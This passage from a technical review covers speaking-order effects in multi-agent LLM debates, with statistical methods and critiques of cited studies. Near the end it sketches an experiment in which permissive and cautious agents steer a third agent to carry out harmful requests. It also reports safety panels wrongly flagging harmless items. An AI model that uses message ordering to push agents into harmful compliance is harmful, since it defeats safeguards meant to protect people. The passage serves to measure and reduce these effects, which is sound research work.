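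The 40 differences are not fully independent, though, because all ten teams answered the same questions and only two models served as the strong agent. Averaged by benchmark, the gain in influence was 8 points on AQuA-RAT, 19 on MMLU-Pro, 21 on GPQA Diamond and 36 on SuperGPQA. Treating these four averages as the data gives a 95% interval of about 3 to 39 points, compared with 17 to 25 for the 40 combinations. For accuracy, the interval widens from 1.4 to 3.3 points to −0.2 to 4.9 points. These wider intervals are more relevant to what to expect on a new benchmark, although using only four benchmarks makes this a strict test. The interval for influence still excludes zero, but the one for accuracy narrowly includes it.

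*Mixed-effects models* handle such overlaps by estimating several sources of variation together. For a mirrored experiment, one could fit

log-odds of a right answer = α + β × *order* + *u* + *v* × *order*

Here *order* is +½ when the strong agent speaks first and −½ when it speaks last, so β is the average order effect. Each question has its own *u*, which captures the question's difficulty, and its own *v*, which captures how far its order effect departs from the average. Estimating *v* requires several runs of each question in each order, because a single pair of runs can't separate a real order effect from chance.

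Xu and colleagues' main mixed-effects model has terms like *u* for benchmarks, teams and their combinations, but none like *v*. It therefore assumes that order has the same average effect on every benchmark, which is doubtful given the spread from 8 to 36 points.

Repeating a question adds less information than it seems to. If each question has *m* debates and the correlation between results on the same question is *r*, the effective number of debates is the actual number divided by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. For example, if 50 questions have 20 debates each and *r* is 0.5, the 1,000 debates contain about as much information about average accuracy as 95 independent ones. Bootstrap methods, which estimate uncertainty by resampling the data, should therefore resample whole questions. Vega-Barbas and colleagues resampled runs, so their intervals describe further runs on the same 15 cases and may be too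 narrow for new cases.

A permutation test is a simple alternative that follows the experiment's design. With mirrored debates, researchers can randomly swap the labels "first" and "last" within each question, recalculate the difference, and repeat thousands of times. The *p*-value is the share of shuffled differences at least as large as the real one. Vega-Barbas and colleagues similarly shuffled model names within each case 99,999 times.

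### Averages that hide opposite effects

An average order effect near zero can mean that order doesn't matter, or that it matters in opposite directions. In the moral debates described earlier, Claude and GPT-4.1 agreed after one round nearly 90% of the time when Claude spoke first, but only 40% when GPT-4.1 did. The average is about 65%, almost the same as the 66% agreement between their independent answers. A study that counterbalanced the order and reported only the average would have found that reading the other model's answer made almost no difference.

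The analysis should therefore include an *interaction* between order and agent, which lets the benefit of speaking first differ from one agent to another. Estimating an interaction takes more data than estimating an average, and small samples produce convincing reversals by chance. With Llama 4 Scout as the weak agent and Gemini 2.5 Flash as the strong one, putting the strong agent first lowered accuracy by 3.0 points on MMLU-Pro and raised it by 5.5 on AQuA-RAT. Each figure comes from 200 questions, so if order changed whether the group was right on 10% of them, the standard error would be about 2.2 points. The drop could easily be noise, and the rise could be too, because there were 40 combinations to choose from.

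### How many questions?

Suppose that each question appears once in each of two orders. Let *d* be the share of questions on which the group is right in one order and wrong in the other, and let δ be the difference in accuracy between the orders. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level, the number of questions is roughly

*N* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*d* − δ²) ÷ δ²

With *d* = 10% and δ = 2.34 points, the accuracy difference Xu and colleagues found, this gives about 1,425 questions and 2,850 debates. Using different questions for the two orders would require nearly 12,700 debates, over four times as many.

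Influence is much easier to study because the effect is larger. With a difference of 21 points and *d* = 30%, the formula gives about 46 disagreements. Only about 45% of questions counted towards the influence measure, so an experimenter would need about 100 questions. An experiment large enough to measure influence can be far too small to detect an effect of order on accuracy.

The value of *d* is a guess until someone runs a pilot. Because *d* includes results that would have changed between two runs in the same order, the pilot should repeat some debates without changing anything. The formula treats questions as the only source of variation, so an experimenter who wants to generalize to other teams and tasks has to sample those as well. The standard deviation across Xu and colleagues' combinations of team and benchmark was 2.94 points. With that much variation, detecting an average accuracy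 difference of one point would require about 68 combinations.

### A position tied to a story

In Liu and colleagues' detective debates, the side accusing the real culprit spoke first in two stories and second in the other two. Participants were right more often when that side spoke first, and the researchers write that the balanced design lets them estimate such position effects "without confounding".

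Each story had versions with the persuasive trick on either side, so the design separates position from the tricks, but not from the story. The table shows accuracy among participants who explained their verdicts, along with two other indications of how hard each story was: how readers of the mystery website that published the stories voted on each suspect's guilt, and how six language models judged the unmanipulated debates.

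| Story | True side spoke | Participants correct | Website votes on the culprit that were "guilty" | Models correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Our Quarterback Is Missing | First | 72% | 82% | 3 of 6 |
| The Diamond Necklace | First | 66% | 58% | 2 of 6 |
| The Mystery of the Leprechaun's Trophy | Second | 51% | 88% | 5 of 6 |
| The Missing Briefcase | Second | 29% | 66% | 3 of 6 |

Participants did best on the two stories in which the true side spoke first. But there are only six ways to choose two stories out of four, so a split this favourable to the first speaker would occur one time in six even if position had no effect. Adding participants would not help, because they would be judging the same four stories.

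The last two columns give some reason to think position mattered. Website readers and language models both did slightly better on the stories where the true side spoke second, so those stories don't look harder in general. But the website readers saw the full story, not a debate, and the models may have their own position biases.

The remedy is to present every story in both orders. This might not have required new speeches. The two sides' opening descriptions and first arguments didn't respond to each other, and each debater was instructed to rebut a fixed summary of the opposing claim and ignore its exact wording, so the debate should still have been readable with the two speeches in each stage swapped.

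*Is That Clear?* (2026), a study of how people work with chatbots that ask clarifying questions, counterbalanced the order of its scenarios. Each participant saw three of six scenarios, following one of 18 schedules. Across the schedules, each scenario appeared three times in each position. Ten people followed each schedule, five in each of the study's two conditions, so a hard scenario could not worsen the results for one position more than for the others.

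### A shuffle missing from one condition

In Hashemi and colleagues' music-market experiment, the program shuffled the song list for every agent in two conditions, one without recommendation counts and one with them. In a third condition, it showed the counts and listed the most recommended songs first, so a preference for the top of the list could be mistaken for herding.

The researchers did this deliberately, to match the human experiment they were adapting, and they acknowledge the problem. They checked which list positions agents chose when no counts were visible. Most models chose fairly evenly, but Gemma 3 4B and GPT-4o mini tended to choose options near the top. Those two models also had the highest correlations between early and later choices when the list was sorted. People preferred the top of the list much more strongly than most models did, so sorting may have exaggerated herding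 more in people than in the models.

This check assumes that position matters equally whether or not counts are visible. To test the assumption, Hashemi and colleagues suggest listing the least popular songs first. Agents that follow popularity would then choose from the bottom of the list, while agents that favour early positions would choose from the top. Another option is to sort by popularity without showing the counts, which would complete the four combinations of counts and sorting.

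The main result doesn't depend on any of this, because herding also appeared when the list was shuffled.

### Six orders tested, one kept

Bandaru and colleagues tried all six speaking orders in their political debates but used only one for the main experiments. The Neutral agent spoke first, the Republican second and the Democrat third, so that no partisan agent would influence the others at the start.

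Fixing the speaking order is good enough for some comparisons. If the Republican agent's attitude changes when the researchers change its gender, the order can't be the direct cause, because it stayed the same. But the order still affects every result, and its effect might be larger for one gender than the other.

The fixed speaking order is a bigger problem for claims about the parties themselves. In the ten middle rounds, the agents always spoke in the cycle Neutral, Republican, Democrat, Neutral. Except at the very start, the Neutral agent therefore always replied directly after the Democrat, and never directly after the Republican. One of the paper's main findings is that Neutral agents consistently sided with Democrats. Either the model's own political leaning or the Democrat's place in the cycle could plausibly explain this.

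Bandaru and colleagues found that final attitudes tended to be the same whichever agent opened, which makes a large effect on those attitudes less likely. Still, the Neutral agent was not an impartial opener if it leaned towards the Democrats from the beginning. Running half the debates in the order Neutral, Democrat, Republican would have kept the same opener without the Democrat always speaking just before the Neutral agent.

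### When a model chooses the next speaker

Letting a model or a scoring rule choose the next speaker defeats the purpose of randomization, because whatever makes an agent likely to be chosen may also make it likely to win. It can still be a sensible way to run a discussion.

Suppose an agent wins 90% of debates on chemistry questions and 50% of debates on other subjects, regardless of when it speaks. If the model that selects speakers has it open the chemistry debates and no others, it will win 90% of the debates it opens and 50% of the rest. Speaking first will appear to raise its win rate by 40 percentage points, even though it has no effect. Adjusting for subject would remove the bias in this example, but the selecting model may also choose speakers based on things that no one recorded, such as how confident a message sounds.

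Shuffling the list of agents that the selecting model reads prevents a preference for the first name, but it does not make the speaking order random, because the model can still choose agents for their expertise or for what they have just written.

When a model chooses who speaks, how best to randomize depends on what researchers want to measure. To evaluate the selection method as a whole, they can randomly assign debates to either that method or a random order and compare the results. To measure the effect of opening, they can draw the first speaker at random and let the model choose from then on. The comparison then includes any effect of the opening message on who speaks later. To study later turns, they can have the program override the model's choice at random with a known probability, say one turn in five, and compare what happens after different agents speak on those turns. In each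 case, the analysis has to use the random assignment. Dropping debates because they later took an unusual course would reintroduce selection bias.

### A test of harmful compliance

The missing test of speaking order and harmful compliance could work as follows.

A user makes the request, and every agent sees it before anyone speaks. This keeps the role of asking separate from the advantage of speaking first. One agent, which pilot tests have shown to be permissive, and another, which they have shown to be cautious, each write a message about what to do. A third agent, with no earlier part in the conversation, reads both messages and can act in a simulated environment, for example by sending an email or moving money. The experiment varies three factors:

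| Factor | Settings |
|---|---|
| Speaking order: who writes first | Permissive agent, cautious agent |
| Message placement: whose message the third agent reads first | Permissive agent's, cautious agent's |
| Status: who has a senior title | Permissive agent, cautious agent, neither |

That makes 12 combinations. The first two factors form the replay experiment described earlier, so they separate the effect of writing first from the effect of appearing first. Status might change either effect. For instance, a senior agent's approval could have the same influence wherever it appears, while an ordinary agent's approval might have influence only if it comes last.

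Each harmful request should have a harmless counterpart with similar wording, to reveal needless refusals. With 200 of each, running every request in two writing orders under three status settings would take 2,400 exchanges between the two writers. The third agent would judge each exchange once in each reading order, for 4,800 decisions. If decisions on the same request differed between two combinations of these conditions 15% of the time, 200 harmful requests would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 7.5 percentage points between the combinations. Averaging over the other factors would normally make smaller order effects detectable.

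The main outcome is whether the third agent carries out the request. The researchers should also record whether any message already contains the harmful material. They should keep every exchange in the analysis, including those in which the permissive agent refuses. It may refuse because the cautious agent spoke first, so excluding those exchanges would remove part of the effect they want to measure.

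With only two writers, the permissive agent speaks first exactly when the cautious agent speaks last. Extra conditions could replace one of them with an agent that gives only factual background, to show whether an early approval encourages compliance or a late objection prevents it. The whole test should use several models as the third agent, because models differ widely in how readily they follow warnings and approvals.

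### What a paper should report

A paper should report the speaking order, where earlier messages appeared in each prompt, and whether agents saw messages from the current round, so that readers can work out what each agent had in its context each time it wrote. It should also state which of the three quantities it estimates.

A report on a debate experiment should explain how each debate got its order and how many debates used each one. Vega-Barbas and colleagues published the random seed used to generate their plan, along with digital fingerprints of the prompt and the cases, so that others can confirm which materials each run used. In the experiments in *Collective order from language models without communication, memory or shared context* (2026), the program changed the letters assigned to roles and the order of the listed teammates from one request to the next. The researchers later reconstructed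 every request from its seed and confirmed that the assignments were uniform and unrelated to the situation. Giving the six possible letter assignments equal weight changed the main results by at most 0.1 percentage points.

Labels need counterbalancing as much as positions do, because a model may favor "Agent 1" or "A" wherever it appears. Lorè and colleagues report that their main experiment always called the two moves A and B and always listed A first. They did not rerun it with the labels or the order reversed, and they call this an unresolved question. A was the cooperative move in all four games, so a model that simply favored the letter A, or the first option, would have looked cooperative.

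The results should include:

- the outcome for each order, or for each agent in each place if there are too many orders to list, along with the average;
- the share of debates whose outcome changed with the order, and the share that changed when the same order ran twice;
- the interaction between order and agent, with an interval, even if it is not statistically significant;
- the number of separate questions, stories and models, since these limit the conclusions more than the number of debates does;
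- missing and discarded debates, broken down by order.

If researchers used only one speaking order, they should state it and limit their conclusions to it. If they tried several before choosing one, they should publish the results for all of them, because a later reader may want to use the system with an order they rejected.

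## Protocols that reduce or use order effects

In a debate, order can affect what agents have read before they write, where their messages appear in a prompt, how readily they concede, and how a judge reads the result. Most remedies address only one of these.

| Remedy | What it changes | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back first answers | What agents have read before they first answer | Message placement in later rounds |
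| Shuffle messages for each reader | Whose message each reader sees last | Readers' preference for a position |
| Judge in both orders | Which verdicts count | The judge's bias |
| Personality prompts | How readily an agent gives way | Speaking order and message placement |
| Put the most shared answer last | Which answer gains from its position | Readers' preference for a position |

Researchers have rarely compared these remedies with each other. Motger and colleagues conclude from their survey that most debate designs are based on convention rather than systematic comparison.

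### Holding back the first answers

Suppose three agents decide by majority vote, and on their own A would answer X while B and C would answer Y. If only one agent has answered and the next agent disagrees, the next agent copies that answer 70% of the time. An agent that sees split answers keeps its own view. When A opens, the second agent copies X 70% of the time, which gives X a majority. Otherwise the second agent says Y, and the third sees a split and also says Y. X therefore wins 70% of the debates that A opens and none of the debates that B or C opens.

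If the program withholds the first answers until all three agents have answered, the vote is one X and two Ys, whichever agent it calls first. This removes the first speaker's advantage but doesn't necessarily make the group more accurate, because the group will now always be wrong if X is the right answer.

This would be a serious problem for the teams that Xu and colleagues tested, which had two copies of a weak model and one strong model. The experiments ran at temperature 0, so the two copies would nearly always agree, and a vote on independent answers would return the weak model's answer. The weak model averaged 41.3% accuracy, compared with 66.4% for sequential debate with the strong agent last. Independent first answers need either a vote that gives better models more weight or a follow-up discussion, where message placement matters again.

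Holding messages back also stops agents from reacting to each other within a round. In *DPBench* (2026), five Gemini 2.5 Flash agents competed for shared resources and acted simultaneously. They deadlocked, with no agent able to proceed, in 90% of 30 runs. One round of messages before acting made no clear difference, but three rounds cut the deadlock rate to about zero. Agents that announce their plans simultaneously may need more rounds to resolve a clash.

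A single buffered (held-back) message can still be useful when agents meet repeatedly. In the ten-round games of Lorè and colleagues, exchanging one buffered sentence before each move reduced the rate at which agents switched moves between rounds, from 63.8% to 18.9%.

### Shuffling messages for each reader

Suppose three agents each read three conflicting answers, *a*, *b* and *c*. Each adopts the last answer it reads with probability 60% and each of the others with probability 20%. If all three read the answers in the order *a*, *b*, *c*, *c* wins a majority in 65% of debates, while *a* and *b* each win one in 10%.

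If the program shuffles the answers separately for each reader, each answer wins a majority 26% of the time. The readers still favour the last message, but it's no longer the same message for all of them. However, 22% of debates end without a majority, up from 14%.

Shuffling the speaking order once per debate is weaker. Every agent speaks last equally often over many debates, but the last answer in each debate still has a 65% chance of winning.

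A speaking order that is fair to the agents doesn't necessarily produce better answers. Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between a fixed order and one drawn at random before each debate. When the agents are interchangeable copies of one model, there's no reason for correct initial answers to be more common at any particular position in the order.

A prompt in *When Identity Skews Debate* (2025) shows each agent the previous responses in random order, without the label marking which one is its own. Batra and colleagues found that this label mattered far more than position, so the shuffling may contribute little to any benefit from the prompt.

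### Judging in both orders

For judges, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends declaring a tie unless one side wins in both orders, the rule that Zheng and colleagues used. With some judges, this rule leaves few decisive verdicts. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measured how often verdicts on 1,120 pairs of answers failed to reverse when the answers were swapped. The rate was 25.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44.4% for Qwen3 4B and 76.2% for Llama 3 8B.

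Suppose a judge compares debaters P and Q on 100 questions, once in each order. P wins in both orders on 45 questions, Q wins in both on 25, and the verdict changes with the order on the other 30. If those 30 are treated as ties worth half a win each, P scores 60%. Averaging the 200 separate verdicts gives the same 60%, since P wins 90 + 30 = 120 of them. The tie rule therefore leaves 30 questions without a winner but doesn't change the overall score. Dropping the ties would raise P's score to 45 ÷ 70, or 64%.

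*What Proves You Wrong* (2026) reports order-sensitive comparisons separately because averaging would hide them. It also treats each pair as one observation, since counting its two readings as independent would double the apparent sample size.

A tie may mean that two answers are equally good or that the judge missed a real difference. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) distinguishes these cases by using pairs of answers with a known relationship. A tie is correct when the answers have the same content and differ only in citation-like formatting, but if both reach the right conclusion and one supports it much more fully, a tie means the judge missed a real difference.

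Researchers can also estimate the judge's bias and subtract it. *DIAL* (2026) draws on statistical models of paired comparisons that include a term for display order:

log-odds that A wins = (quality of A − quality of B) ± γ

The term γ is added when A comes first and subtracted when it comes second. If A wins 70% of the time when first and 40% when second, the log-odds are 0.85 and −0.41. Their average, 0.22, is the quality difference, which corresponds to a 55.5% win rate with no position bias. The position bias, γ, is 0.63. This method keeps a small preference for A that a strict tie rule might discard. However, it assumes the bias is constant, whereas sensitivity to order varies with the task and the difficulty of the comparison.

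Judging a debate in both orders takes two human judges, because someone who has read it in one order can't judge it afresh in the other. In the detective debates of Liu and colleagues, people were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. If two such readers, one for each order, judged independently, they would both be right in 26% of debates, both be wrong in 22%, and disagree in 52%. When they agreed, they would be right 54% of the time, only slightly better than the 52% for one reader and a random order.

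### Making the last speaker less agreeable

Xu and colleagues tried to help the strong agent while keeping it last in the speaking order, where it had less influence. They gave either the strong agent or both weak agents a personality prompt based on the Big Five, a standard model of personality in psychology.

The low-agreeableness prompt tells an agent to challenge flaws in others' reasoning and "resist updating your answer unless strong counter-evidence is provided". The high-agreeableness prompt tells it to accommodate others and lean towards compromise.

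| Order and prompt | Strong-agent influence | Group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Strong agent last, no prompt | 58.8% | 66.4% |
| Strong agent last and less agreeable | 68.4% | 68.1% |
| The same, with weak agents more agreeable | 71.4% | 67.2% |
| Strong agent last, weak agents more agreeable | 62.6% | 66.4% |
| Strong agent last, weak agents less agreeable | 54.0% | 64.0% |
| Strong agent last and more agreeable | 47.8% | 61.3% |
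| Strong agent first, no prompt | 79.8% | 68.8% |

Making the strong agent less agreeable raised its influence by 9.55 points and accuracy by 1.64 points. This recovered 45% of the influence it lost by speaking last and 70% of the lost accuracy. Making the weak agents more agreeable as well added another 3 points of influence, but accuracy fell by 0.85 points.

Restoring influence is therefore the wrong goal. The strong models were wrong on 38% of questions when they worked alone, so winning more disagreements helps only when their answers are correct. Weak agents can still object to a strong agent that resists changing its answer, but weak agents told to compromise may give up good objections along with bad ones. The drop of 0.85 points is only about seven questions in 798 for an average team, and Xu and colleagues report no significance test, so the safer conclusion is that the extra influence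 brought no benefit.

Some of the change may come from having a personality prompt at all. Xu and colleagues also tested extraversion prompts, and whichever side got one lost 3 to 4 points of influence, whether the prompt made it more outgoing or less. The weak agents lost a similar 3.8 points when prompted to be more agreeable. The baseline agents had no personality prompt, so a control prompt with five neutral traits would help test this. If any such prompt reduces an agent's influence, low agreeableness has a larger effect than the measured 9.55-point gain.

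The accuracy gain may also depend on the prompt's wording. Xu and colleagues tested simpler prompts, which name the trait without describing how to behave, on teams of GPT-4o mini and Gemini 3 Flash. The best of the eight prompts, which told the strong agent to be less agreeable, gave 74.2% accuracy, slightly below the 74.4% that the same team averaged with no prompt.

Using this prompt requires knowing which agent is strongest, because making the weak agents less agreeable lowered accuracy by 2.4 points. But if the strongest agent is known, it could speak first instead, which did slightly better. The prompt makes more sense when the task fixes the order, for example when a reviewer has to see the work before commenting.

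### Putting the most shared answer last

Where readers favour late messages, a program can try to put the right answer there. Zhang and colleagues' reordering algorithm uses agreement as a stand-in for correctness:

1. Every agent answers independently.
2. The program scores each agent's answer by how many other agents gave the same one.
3. It arranges the messages from the lowest score to the highest, so the most shared answer comes last.
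4. Every agent reads the messages in that sequence and updates its answer.
5. The program scores the new answers and repeats the process for the next round.

If five of ten agents answer A, three answer B and two answer C, their respective scores are 4, 2 and 1, so the readers see the two Cs, then the three Bs, then the five As. If A is right, this order matches Truth Last, the arrangement that uses the answer key. If B is right, the algorithm still puts the As last, where Truth Last would put the Bs.

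Reordering raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on logical deduction by 8.8 points, while Truth Last raised it by 22.8. Across 25 combinations of model and task, the average gain was 2.5 points for reordering and 8.4 for Truth Last. The table compares some of the results with a majority vote on independent answers.

| Model and task | Vote only | Standard debate | Reordered debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, logical deduction | 54.0% | 41.2% | 50.0% |
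| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, logical deduction | 86.8% | 76.0% | 85.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, geometric shapes | 74.0% | 65.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, logical deduction | 60.2% | 70.4% | 72.0% |
| qwen-plus, geometric shapes | 54.8% | 65.2% | 66.0% |

The algorithm's three largest gains, shown in the first three rows, came where standard debate fell furthest below the vote. Reordering brought accuracy back to roughly the level of the vote, or part of the way there. It added little in the last two rows, where debate already beat the vote by about ten points. Much of the algorithm's benefit may come from stopping debates from overturning a correct majority.

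The algorithm also protects a wrong majority. If six of ten agents agree on a wrong answer, it puts the four right answers first and the six wrong ones last, which is the Truth First arrangement. The wrong answer then has both more supporters and the favoured position. A majority vote would also have been wrong, so the loss comes from debates in which the minority would otherwise have persuaded the others.

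Let *m* be the share of questions on which the initial majority is right. Reordering improves accuracy when

*m* × (share of right majorities it saves) > (1 − *m*) × (share of wrong majorities it keeps from being corrected)

For Qwen2.5-3B on logical deduction, *m* is about 54%, judging by the vote. Standard debate ended with the right answer on only 41.2% of questions, so it must have lost at least 12.8 of every 54 right majorities, or 24%, leaving many for the algorithm to save. Zhang and colleagues' accuracy figures combine questions with right and wrong majorities, so they don't show how many corrections the algorithm prevented. On harder questions, where *m* is lower, the algorithm could prevent more corrections than the number of right majorities it saves.

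Agreement also becomes weaker evidence after the first round, because agents may have copied each other. The algorithm needs enough agents for the scores to be informative. On geometric shapes, it lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 59.2% to 58.0% with three agents, but raised it from 64.8% to 68.4% with ten.

### A comparison of turn-order policies

In March 2026, Zargari Marandi (2026), in *The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality*, compared several ways to organise turns. Three open models with 3 to 21 billion parameters forecast how world events would affect US inflation. Each policy had 100 two-round debates, covering 20 events with five random seeds each:

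- In the *within-round* policy, agents speak in a shuffled order and read only messages from the current round.
- In the *cross-round* policy, they read only messages from the previous round.
- The *rank-adaptive* policy adds a judge model to the cross-round policy. Agents with higher scores tend to speak earlier in the next round, and the agent with the lowest score stays silent.
- In the *no-interaction* baseline, agents never read each other's messages.

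The peer-reference rate is the share of turns in which an agent mentions another agent along with a word such as "agree" or "challenge". The consensus score is

1 − (variance of final forecasts ÷ variance of first forecasts)

with negative values set to zero.

| Policy | Peer-reference rate | Consensus score |
|---|---|---|
| Within-round | 0.320 | 0.434 |
| Cross-round | 0.282 | 0.359 |
| Rank-adaptive | 0.256 | 0.647 |
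| No interaction | not applicable | 0.325 |

Zargari Marandi interprets this as a trade-off between interaction and convergence. The within-round and rank-adaptive policies differ significantly on both measures, but these differences could have simpler explanations in the study's design.

An agent can refer to its peers only if it has read their responses. This is possible in four of six turns under the within-round policy, three of six under cross-round and two of five under rank-adaptive. Dividing the raw reference rates by these shares gives 48%, 56% and 64%, which reverses the ranking and shows that rank-adaptive agents referred to their peers most often when they could.

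The higher consensus probably doesn't come from turn order either. Under the rank-adaptive policy, agents in round two read only round-one messages, so their speaking order doesn't change what they read, and there is no third round for it to affect. The remaining difference from the cross-round policy is that one agent stays silent.

Silencing an agent can raise the consensus score even if no agent changes its forecast. Suppose three agents forecast 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and the judge silences the third. If the other two repeat their forecasts and the final variance covers only them, the score is above 0.9. The study also didn't measure whether the forecasts were accurate, so the agents could have converged on an inaccurate one.

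### Adaptive and interruptible turns

In other work from 2026, the conversation determines who speaks, as in the *Shaping Opinion* simulator, or what each agent reads. *Group Perspective Matters* (2026) trains a separate model to choose which peers each debater reads in the next round, based partly on the debaters' uncertainty. The model is meant to block misleading responses and let useful ones through. This changes who can influence whom, regardless of speaking order.

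In *Learning to Interrupt in Language-based Multi-agent Communication* (2026), the speaker sends its message in chunks of 16 tokens, and after each chunk the listener decides whether to interrupt. Models given only a prompt for this decision interrupted too early. In a meeting-scheduling task, they interrupted after the first chunk 87.6% of the time, although a typical message had about four chunks. They then missed information and needed more messages, 15.0 on average instead of 11.5.

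To train better listeners, the researchers simulated how conversations would continue after an interruption at each possible point. They labelled an interruption as good if it reduced total tokens without hurting the result, and fine-tuned the listener on these labels. The trained system, HandRaiser, reduced communication by 32.2% on average, with similar or better results. When a Llama 8B moderator could interrupt two debaters, it picked the right side 58.3% of the time, compared with 52.0% without interruptions, and used about half the tokens.

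The experiments measured cost and task success, so they don't show whether interruptions reduce order effects, and interruptions could create new ones. A moderator that becomes confident during the first side's argument may hear less of the second side's, and a listener that interrupts may never receive an argument near the end of a message. When two agents want to interrupt, the researchers suggest first come, first served, which would favour the faster model. Repeating the debates with the sides swapped would show whether any of these effects changes the winner.

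### Tests on safety tasks

Most of these remedies have not been tested directly on harmful compliance. The experiments on personality prompts, reordering, turn-order policies and interruptions used exam questions, puzzles, forecasts and scheduling tasks.

The closest evidence on having agents answer independently first comes from Hu and Qu's safety panel. Its members wrongly flagged 21.6% of harmless items when they judged alone and 100% after the scripted wrong warnings. Follow-up prompts reversed only part of this effect, so hiding early verdicts from other reviewers until they have voted looks safer than trying to correct the influence afterwards. The benefit would probably be smaller in an ordinary panel, because real peers would be right more often than the scripted ones.

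Voting separately also didn't make the reviewers' errors independent. If it had, the panel would have raised false alarms on only 8.6% of harmless items. The actual rate was higher because some harmless items look dangerous to many reviewers, which changing the speaking order cannot fix.

The other remedies could make agents either more or less likely to refuse a harmful request. A less agreeable agent would keep to its decision, whether that was to refuse or to help. Putting the most common answer last would strengthen the majority, whether it was cautious or permissive. Holding messages back stops an early approval from influencing the other agents' first answers, but a permissive agent may still write harmful instructions, so the program should check the messages before releasing them.
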